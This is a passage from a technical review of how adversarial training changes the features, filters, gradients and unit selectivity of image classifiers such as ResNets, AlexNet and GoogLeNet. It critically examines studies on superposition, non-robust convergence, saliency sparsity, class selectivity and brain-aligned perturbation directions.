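The true features of trained ResNet-18s are unknown, so Gorton and Lewis used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a few active features at a time. It rebuilt the activations of more robust networks more accurately. They take this as a sign that features overlap less in those networks, and can think of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that robust networks ignore fine detail, so their activations vary in fewer ways and are easier to rebuild.

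*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), which studies small artificial networks and vision transformers, concludes that overlap between features is sufficient for vulnerability but not necessary. A first-layer filter illustrates why overlap is not necessary, since a perturbation can change the filter's response by ε‖w‖₁ even if the filter represents only one feature.

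Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found more direct evidence against a simple link. They also use a sparse autoencoder, but they measure each feature's share p of the total activation and compute an effective number of features:

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four features with equal shares give F = 4. Shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 give about 2.6, because one feature dominates. Dividing F by the number of units gives the amount of superposition, so these examples score 2 and 1.3 in a layer of two units.

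If overlap caused vulnerability, adversarial training should always reduce the number of effective features. Bereska and colleagues tested fully connected networks, convolutional networks and ResNet-18 on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. Adversarial training reduced the number on harder tasks or in smaller networks, but on simple tasks with plenty of units it could increase the number while making the network more robust.

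*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) proposes that reduced overlap is a by-product of adversarial training, which makes a network lose features that small perturbations can easily change and so leaves fewer features to fit into the same units. In its experiments, adversarially trained models dropped more features than ordinary ones, and the dropped features had more interference on average than those that remained. This explanation doesn't cover the cases where the number of effective features rose.

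Replacing units with directions wouldn't end the dispute about detectors, because directions can fail the same test. Oikarinen and colleagues count any single number computed from the image as a unit, including the activation along a direction or of a sparse autoencoder feature, and the normalized sensitivity of Guo and colleagues applies to all of these without modification. In a ResNet, the score for "dog" is, apart from a constant, the activation along a direction across the last layer's units, and an attack on that class is designed to change it. A direction found by Klindt's method or a sparse autoencoder may be more stable than the units it combines, but this has to be measured on perturbed images.

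## How training changes the sensitivity of units

Ordinary training optimizes a network to classify clean images correctly. Many settings of the weights would achieve this, and some of them would also make the network resistant to perturbations. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves that, in a simplified setting, gradient descent converges to weights that leave the network vulnerable to perturbations.

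### How one perturbation adds up over many units

The proof uses fully connected two-layer networks that sort inputs into two classes, +1 and −1. The first layer consists of ReLU units. The output is a weighted sum of their activations, and its sign gives the class. Each input is a vector of d numbers with an L2 norm of √d.

One of the paper's examples shows how the weakness arises. With d = 10,000, there are 10,000 training inputs, each with a single nonzero entry, equal to 100, in a different place. The first 5,000 belong to class +1 and the rest to class −1. The network has one unit per input, whose only nonzero weight is at that input's nonzero entry. It adds the activations of the first 5,000 units and subtracts those of the others. Both of the following networks have this form and output the correct label, exactly +1 or −1, for every training input.

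| | Weight | Bias | Pre-activation for the unit's own input | Pre-activation for any other input | L2 norm needed to change the class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.02 | −1 | 1 | −1 | at least 50 |
| Network B | 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.83 is enough |

In network B, every unit except one is exactly at its switching point. To make the network misclassify an input from class +1, an attacker adds 0.04 to each of the 5,000 entries that belong to class −1. This perturbation has a norm of 0.04 × √5,000, or 2.83, while the input's own norm is 100. Each of the 5,000 units rises by 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0004, but together they lower the output by 2, from +1 to −1. The same perturbation works on all 5,000 inputs in the class. It has no effect in network A, because the negative biases keep those units far below their thresholds.

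None of network B's units would look sensitive if a researcher examined them one at a time. The network is vulnerable because thousands of tiny changes push the output in the same direction.

Training tends towards networks like B because of what happens after every training input is on the correct side. The loss can still fall if the weights grow, and earlier work showed that they then settle into particular proportions. Roughly, these are the proportions of the smallest weights and biases that give every training input an output of at least 1 on the correct side. Network B's weights are half as large as network A's, and it needs no biases. (Strictly, training reaches a stationary point of this problem, which may not be the smallest solution.)

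Vardi and colleagues prove that every network that training can converge to in this way has the same weakness, however many units it has. If the m training inputs are reasonably balanced between the classes, a single perturbation, with its sign reversed for one class, changes the network's answer for all of them. The norm of this perturbation is at most a constant times √(d/m). If at least m units are available, there is also a network whose answers change only under perturbations with norm proportional to √d.

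The proof requires the training inputs to be nearly perpendicular to one another:

m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1))

Here p is the largest absolute inner product between two different inputs. For random inputs with as many values as a 224 × 224 colour photograph, the condition allows a training set of only about 40 inputs. Real photographs resemble one another, which makes the condition even stricter. An extension of the theorem applies the condition only to inputs whose output is exactly at the margin of 1, but these could also be numerous and similar.

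Experiments suggest that the effect extends beyond the cases covered by the proof. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on random inputs with d entries each, where d was at most 1,000, and used up to d^1.5 inputs (about 32,000 for the largest d). In every case, a single perturbation with a norm well below √d changed the answers for all the inputs close to the margin, which made up at least 92% of the training set. Varying the number of units from 100 to 8,000 made almost no difference. But the labels were also random, and training continued until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, well past the point where training an image classifier normally stops. The theory therefore offers a possible mechanism for convolutional networks but does not show that it operates in them. Tsuzuku and Sato used single waves to exploit a similar weakness in trained convolutional networks, though they attributed it to convolution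 itself.

### Adversarial training as a penalty on the gradient

Adversarial training penalizes networks that are highly sensitive to small input perturbations. To first order, an L∞ perturbation of size ε can change an output with gradient g by about ε‖g‖₁. Training on the perturbed images that most increase the loss therefore works much like ordinary training with an added penalty on ‖g‖₁.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a version of this for two-layer ReLU networks with two classes. They let the numbers of training images and units grow while ε and the usual penalty on large weights shrink at matching rates. Among the classifiers with the lowest possible loss, training then yields one that minimizes the average ‖g‖₁ plus a measure of weight size. Penalizing an L1 norm tends to push many entries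 to zero, which would explain why saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the class score, are mostly blank for adversarially trained networks and noisy for ordinary ones.

The theorem covers a variant of adversarial training that matches the usual procedure only for certain loss functions. It also describes the best possible weights, which training may not find. But measurements on a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet agree with it. Adversarially trained versions had a lower average ‖g‖₁ and more gradient entries close to zero, even when ε was so small that clean accuracy barely fell.

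Counting the gradient entries below a fixed cut-off does not separate sparsity from size, since halving the whole gradient also puts more entries below the cut-off. Lunk and colleagues therefore also report Hoyer sparsity, which depends only on the ratio ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ and the number of entries. The gradients (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) have the same L2 norm, but the first has a ratio of 2 and a Hoyer sparsity of 0, while the second has a ratio of 1 and a Hoyer sparsity of 1. Halving either gradient leaves its ratio and Hoyer sparsity unchanged. Hoyer sparsity rose with ε in networks trained against L∞ perturbations, so this training changes the pattern of the gradient as well as its size. Training against L2 perturbations did not raise Hoyer sparsity, and neither did a stronger penalty on the weights.

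Since ‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂ is also the estimated ratio of the worst-case change to the change from noise, training against L∞ perturbations should make these two changes closer in size.

These measurements concern the class score, whose gradient can be small even when individual units are sensitive, because the changes in those units can cancel out. Guo and colleagues attacked individual units and found that those in the last layer do become much less sensitive, at least after training against L2 perturbations. The gradients of units in earlier layers would have to be measured separately.

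### Smoother filters

Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, looked for changes in the filters and units themselves. They compared ordinary versions of three networks with versions trained against L2 perturbations with ε = 3. They measured the smoothness of each filter by its total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring weights. Each pair of figures in the table gives the ordinary network first and the adversarially trained one second.

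| | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 56.5%, 39.8% | 69.8%, 43.6% | 76.1%, 57.9% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 0.2%, 22.3% | 0.1%, 31.2% | 0.4%, 36.1% |
| Average total variation of the filters | 110, 64 | 37, 23 | 18, 20 |
| Accuracy under Gaussian noise | 10.8%, 56.0% | 56.4%, 26.6% | 45.7%, 33.6% |

The last row covers only images that both versions of a network classify correctly without noise.

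Chen and colleagues conclude that adversarial training makes filters much smoother. Their averages support this for AlexNet and GoogLeNet but not for ResNet-50, where only the early filters became smoother. Their measure of smoothness, total variation, also depends on the size of the weights. Halving all of a filter's weights makes it count as twice as smooth, even though this would have no effect on the unit in a network with batch normalization. Dividing each filter's total variation by its norm would remove this dependence.

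One experiment tested whether smooth filters block noise by adding the mildest Gaussian noise from ImageNet-C to input images and measuring the total variation of AlexNet's feature maps. The noise made the first-layer maps rougher in the ordinary network but hardly changed them in the adversarially trained one. The difference between the networks was smaller in later layers, so most of the effect seems to arise early in the network.

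This test can't show that the filters block noise, because smooth filters also make the noise in a feature map smoother. Independent input noise with standard deviation σ adds noise with standard deviation σ‖w‖₂ to a first-layer pre-activation, whether the weights are smooth or jagged. The two-pixel filters [1, 1] and [1, −1] pass the same amount of noise at each position. But with [1, 1], neighbouring positions share a pixel that has the same sign in both sums, so their noise tends to rise and fall together and the map looks smoother.

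Smooth filters can still help, because they respond more strongly to most photographs. On a patch where both pixels have brightness 0.5, [1, 1] gives 1 and [1, −1] gives 0, so the noise is a smaller share of the first filter's response. Comparing the noise in each map with the map's variation over clean images would measure the size of this effect.

Smooth early filters are not enough to make a classifier resist noise. Adversarial training smoothed the early filters of both AlexNet and GoogLeNet, but it improved AlexNet's accuracy under Gaussian noise fivefold and roughly halved GoogLeNet's.

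### More colour and texture detectors

Chen and colleagues then ran Network Dissection on 1,152 channels of AlexNet, 5,808 of GoogLeNet and 3,904 of ResNet-50, using activations after ReLU. The adversarially trained GoogLeNet had 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors than the ordinary one, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer object-part detectors. In AlexNet, colour detectors increased by 117% and texture detectors by 7%, while object detectors fell by 28%. Adversarial training generally changed later layers the most.

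The remaining object detectors also tended to detect simpler objects. The adversarially trained AlexNet had 30 fewer dog detectors and 13 fewer cat detectors, but 40 more for sky and 12 more for ceilings. Its units matched an average of 22.4 concepts each at an IoU of at least 0.01, compared with 26.1 in the ordinary network.

Dong and colleagues also found more texture detectors in three networks after adversarial training. But the change isn't specific to adversarial training, since Chen and colleagues found a similar shift in a ResNet-50 trained on images whose textures had been replaced at random.

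The concepts used to label units come from labelled natural images, and an attacker can use images that match none of them. The finding that robust units match fewer concepts therefore doesn't establish that an attacker has fewer inputs to exploit, as Chen and colleagues argue it does. Network Dissection also sets each unit's threshold from that unit's own activations, so it doesn't measure whether a unit has become weaker overall or how much a perturbation would change its activation.

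The adversarially trained networks relied more on shape than the ordinary networks did, even though they had more texture detectors. On images that combine one object's shape with another's texture, such as a cat with elephant skin, they chose the shape in about 67% of the cases where they chose either the shape or the texture, compared with 25% for the ordinary networks. Chen and colleagues then set each channel to zero in turn and counted the answers that changed. In the ordinary AlexNet, zeroing a texture detector changed nearly twice as many texture-based answers as shape-based ones. In the adversarially trained AlexNet, it changed about as many of each. A "texture" unit can therefore help a network recognize shapes, perhaps because stripes and bars also occur along the outlines of objects.

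### Training units to be more or less selective

Adversarial training changes many properties of a network at once. In *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) instead tried to control one property, class selectivity, and measured its effect on robustness.

For each unit, they average the activation after ReLU over the feature map, and then over the images in each class. With μ₁ for the highest class average and μ₂ for the average over all the other classes, the selectivity index is

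SI = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

A unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for everything else has an index of 0.5. The index is 0 if the unit is equally active for all classes and 1 if it is active for only one. During training, they add a term to the loss:

loss = classification loss − α · (average SI)

A positive α makes units more selective and a negative α makes them less so. Averaging within each layer first and then over layers keeps wide layers from dominating the average. The average excludes the final layer, whose units have to be selective.

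The experiments used ResNet18 and ResNet50 trained on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes of small photographs, and ResNet20 trained on CIFAR-10. For each value of α, they included 20 copies each of ResNet18 and ResNet20 and 5 copies of ResNet50, all trained from different random starts.

#### Opposite effects on corruptions and attacks

Lower selectivity made the networks more robust to corruptions. ResNet18's average accuracy on corrupted Tiny ImageNet rose from 13.5% with α = 0 to 17% with α = −2, and it improved on all 15 types of corruption. ResNet50 improved on 14 of the 15. On CIFAR-10, ResNet20 improved on 14 of 19 types. Because selectivity also affects accuracy on clean images, Leavitt and Morcos repeated the comparison after dividing each network's corrupted accuracy by its clean accuracy. The benefit of low selectivity remained. The harm from high selectivity was less clear in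 ResNet18, possibly because the accuracy of those networks was already close to chance.

The order reversed under FGSM and PGD. Networks with lower selectivity made more errors once the perturbations were large enough to outweigh the differences in clean accuracy. The only exception was ResNet20, where the two most selective settings followed this pattern less closely.

The PGD attack was weaker than its stated limit of 16/255 suggests. It used steps of 0.0001, so if pixel values run from 0 to 1, forty steps from the clean image change a pixel by at most 0.004, or about one grey level. Reaching the limit would take more than 600 steps. The PGD results therefore mainly concern very small perturbations.

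#### How easily each unit moves

To explain the reversal, Leavitt and Morcos computed the L2 norm of the input-unit gradient for every unit and image. They then measured how much this norm varies from image to image, using the coefficient of variation:

CV = standard deviation of the norms / average of the norms

A unit with norms of 1, 1, 1 and 1 on four images has a coefficient of variation (CV) of 0. A unit with norms of 0, 0, 0 and 4 has the same average but a CV of 1.73, because a perturbation can easily change its activation on one image but can't change it on the others. A second CV measures how much the average norm varies across the units of each layer.

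Units in high-selectivity networks varied more in sensitivity from image to image. They also differed more from one another, though less consistently in ResNet18's later layers. Leavitt and Morcos conclude that low selectivity creates a larger attack surface because more units respond reliably to a perturbation on any given image. Many units in a selective network respond on only a few images.

This fits the two-layer example, in which an attack succeeds by moving thousands of units slightly. But part of the link between selectivity and variation is nearly automatic. If a unit is off everywhere in an image, its gradient after ReLU is zero. If a unit is active on a share q of images, with the same gradient norm on each of those, its CV is √((1 − q)/q), which is 1 for q = 0.5 and 3 for q = 0.1. Making units respond to fewer classes will often make them active on fewer images, and that alone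 raises the CV.

Units in low-selectivity networks also had larger gradients on average, so their activations were easier to change, and the gradients of the networks' outputs were larger too. An attacker perturbs one image at a time, so larger gradients on that image help the attacker directly, while variation between images matters only if it means that fewer units can be changed on each one. Separating the two explanations would require networks with the same average gradient but different amounts of variation between images.

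The variation also doesn't explain why networks with low selectivity handle corruptions better even though they have more sensitive units. Low selectivity may help because it spreads information about a class over many units, which lets the effects of random noise partly cancel in the output, as they do in a single filter's weighted sum.

Leavitt and Morcos also subtracted each layer's perturbed activations from its clean ones and measured the number of independent directions needed to explain 95% of the variance in the differences. In early layers, this number was higher for adversarial perturbations than for corruptions, and higher in low-selectivity networks. They interpret a higher number as a sign that a perturbation affects more units. However, a perturbation can affect many units even when the number is low. In network B, the attack on class +1 moves half of all the units, but by the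 same amounts for every input, so all the differences lie in one direction.

#### The check for gradient masking

High selectivity could cause gradient masking, since selective units are off for many images. To check this, Leavitt and Morcos computed adversarial images on networks trained with α = 0 and tested all the other networks on those images, so masked gradients in the tested networks could not interfere with the attack. For strong perturbations, the high-selectivity networks still made fewer errors than the low-selectivity ones. Leavitt and Morcos concluded that masking does not fully explain the robustness of the high-selectivity networks.

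The cautious wording is appropriate because the check shows resistance only to perturbations designed for another network. Those perturbations may exploit features that a highly selective network doesn't use, and a perturbation designed for the selective network could do much more damage. The gradient-free attacks that Maini and colleagues used would be a better check, since they target the network being tested.

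#### Robust training and selectivity

Leavitt and Morcos also tested whether changing robustness changes selectivity. Training with AugMix, which mixes several altered versions of each image and improves robustness to corruptions, lowered selectivity by about as much as setting α between −0.1 and −0.2. Training on PGD images raised selectivity, and more PGD steps raised it further. They conclude that selectivity and robustness causally affect each other. However, both training methods change much else in a network, so something other than greater robustness may have changed selectivity.

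A higher index after adversarial training doesn't necessarily mean that units detect classes better. For example, if the unit that averages 3 for dogs and 1 for other classes is always active, raising its threshold by 0.5 lowers the averages to 2.5 and 0.5. The index then rises from 0.5 to 0.67, although the filter is the same. PGD training also left more units permanently off, and their number grew with the number of PGD steps. These units have an index of 0, and the rise in selectivity was clearest when they were excluded. Higher thresholds could explain both the rise in selectivity and the inactive units. They would also explain how selectivity can rise in adversarially trained networks that have fewer object detectors, although the two studies used different networks and attacks.

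### Directions that several networks share

*Targeted Perturbations Reveal Brain-Like Local Coding Axes* (McNeal and Ratan Murty, 2025) compares the sensitivity of weighted sums of units in ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The weights were fitted to brain scans of four people looking at photographs, so that each sum predicts the response of one voxel, a small block of brain tissue, in a region that responds to faces, bodies or places. Fourteen ordinary networks and several adversarially trained ResNet-50s predicted these responses about equally accurately.

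An adversarial sensitivity function plots the largest change found in a voxel's predicted response against ε, the L2 limit on the perturbation. The function rose steeply for ordinary networks, which were already highly sensitive at ε = 1, and much more slowly for adversarially trained networks. Random noise of the same size as the perturbations had very little effect.

The networks also differed in which perturbations changed their predictions. When McNeal and Ratan Murty computed a perturbation on one ordinary network and applied it to another, the second network's predictions hardly changed, even though both networks predicted the same voxels. Perturbations computed on adversarially trained networks transferred better, especially to other adversarially trained networks. The researchers also compared all the directions in which changing an image affected the predictions for 50 voxels, not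 just the most effective direction. These sets of directions barely overlapped between ordinary networks but overlapped more between adversarially trained ones.

Some of that overlap may come from the choice of networks. The adversarially trained models all had the same architecture, while the ordinary ones had many different ones. A fairer comparison would use several ordinary ResNet-50s trained from different random starts.

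In another test, McNeal and Ratan Murty enlarged each perturbation until it changed the prediction by a fixed amount. For adversarially trained networks, perturbations that raised the predicted response of the face region made images look more like faces, and those that lowered it removed facial features. Perturbations for ordinary networks remained invisible. This suggests that adversarially trained networks respond to visible content that also matters to people. However, perturbations for these networks had to be much larger to have the same effect, and larger changes are easier to see and more likely to affect other networks. McNeal and Ratan Murty controlled for size with random noise, but not with equally large perturbations from ordinary networks.

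The "brain-like" in the title is also still a prediction, because the study included no brain scans of people viewing the perturbed images. Guo and colleagues' recordings from a monkey give reason not to assume that the brain ignores small perturbations.

### Better features or weaker responses

A unit can become less sensitive because its filter responds to more stable features or because it responds less to everything. Suppose the worst perturbation changes an ordinary unit's value by 1, and its values over natural images have a standard deviation of 2.

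| | Standard deviation over natural images | Worst-case change | Change divided by standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary unit | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Same filter, weights and bias halved | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| More stable filter | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Halving the weights and bias does not usefully reduce sensitivity, because the next layer can compensate by doubling its own weights. The last column shows the difference, using the normalized sensitivity that Guo and colleagues used.

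The adversarially trained units in the last layer were far less sensitive even on this measure, so smaller responses alone can't explain the effect of adversarial training there. The comparison by McNeal and Ratan Murty also suggests this. Their networks all predict the same brain responses about equally well, so the predictions should vary by similar amounts over natural images, yet the adversarially trained networks' predictions change much less under attack.

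However, more stable features are not necessarily better. The adversarially trained ResNet-50 lost 18 percentage points of clean accuracy, and the units that respond to fewer concepts may no longer carry information that the ordinary network used.

Adversarially trained networks also seem to ignore weak signals. In the study by Chen and colleagues, replacing ordinary training with adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C's low-contrast images from 18% to 2% for AlexNet, from 79% to 22% for GoogLeNet and from 62% to 3% for ResNet-50. Lowering the contrast shrinks the differences between pixels without adding a misleading pattern, and a network trained to ignore small differences may ignore these too. High thresholds, including those of the thresholding filters, would have this effect, but changes in later layers could too.

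It is easiest to tell in the first layer whether a unit is less sensitive because its filter is more stable or because its threshold is higher. Before activation, the bias affects neither the worst-case change, ε‖w‖₁, nor the standard deviation of w·x over natural images. Researchers can compute the ratio of the first to the second from the weights and a set of clean images, without running an attack. If adversarial training lowers this ratio, the filters have become more stable. If the ratio stays the same but the activations change less, higher thresholds explain the reduced sensitivity.

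In deeper layers, the thresholds of earlier units also affect the pre-activation, so the ratio can't separate the two. An experiment could instead raise the thresholds of an ordinary network until its units are active as often as those of an adversarially trained one, retrain only the final layer, and attack both networks. If the adversarially trained network still had an advantage, something other than how often its units are active would have to explain it. Recording both networks' activations as the contrast falls would show whether the low-contrast errors begin with units switching off or in the layers that receive their outputs.
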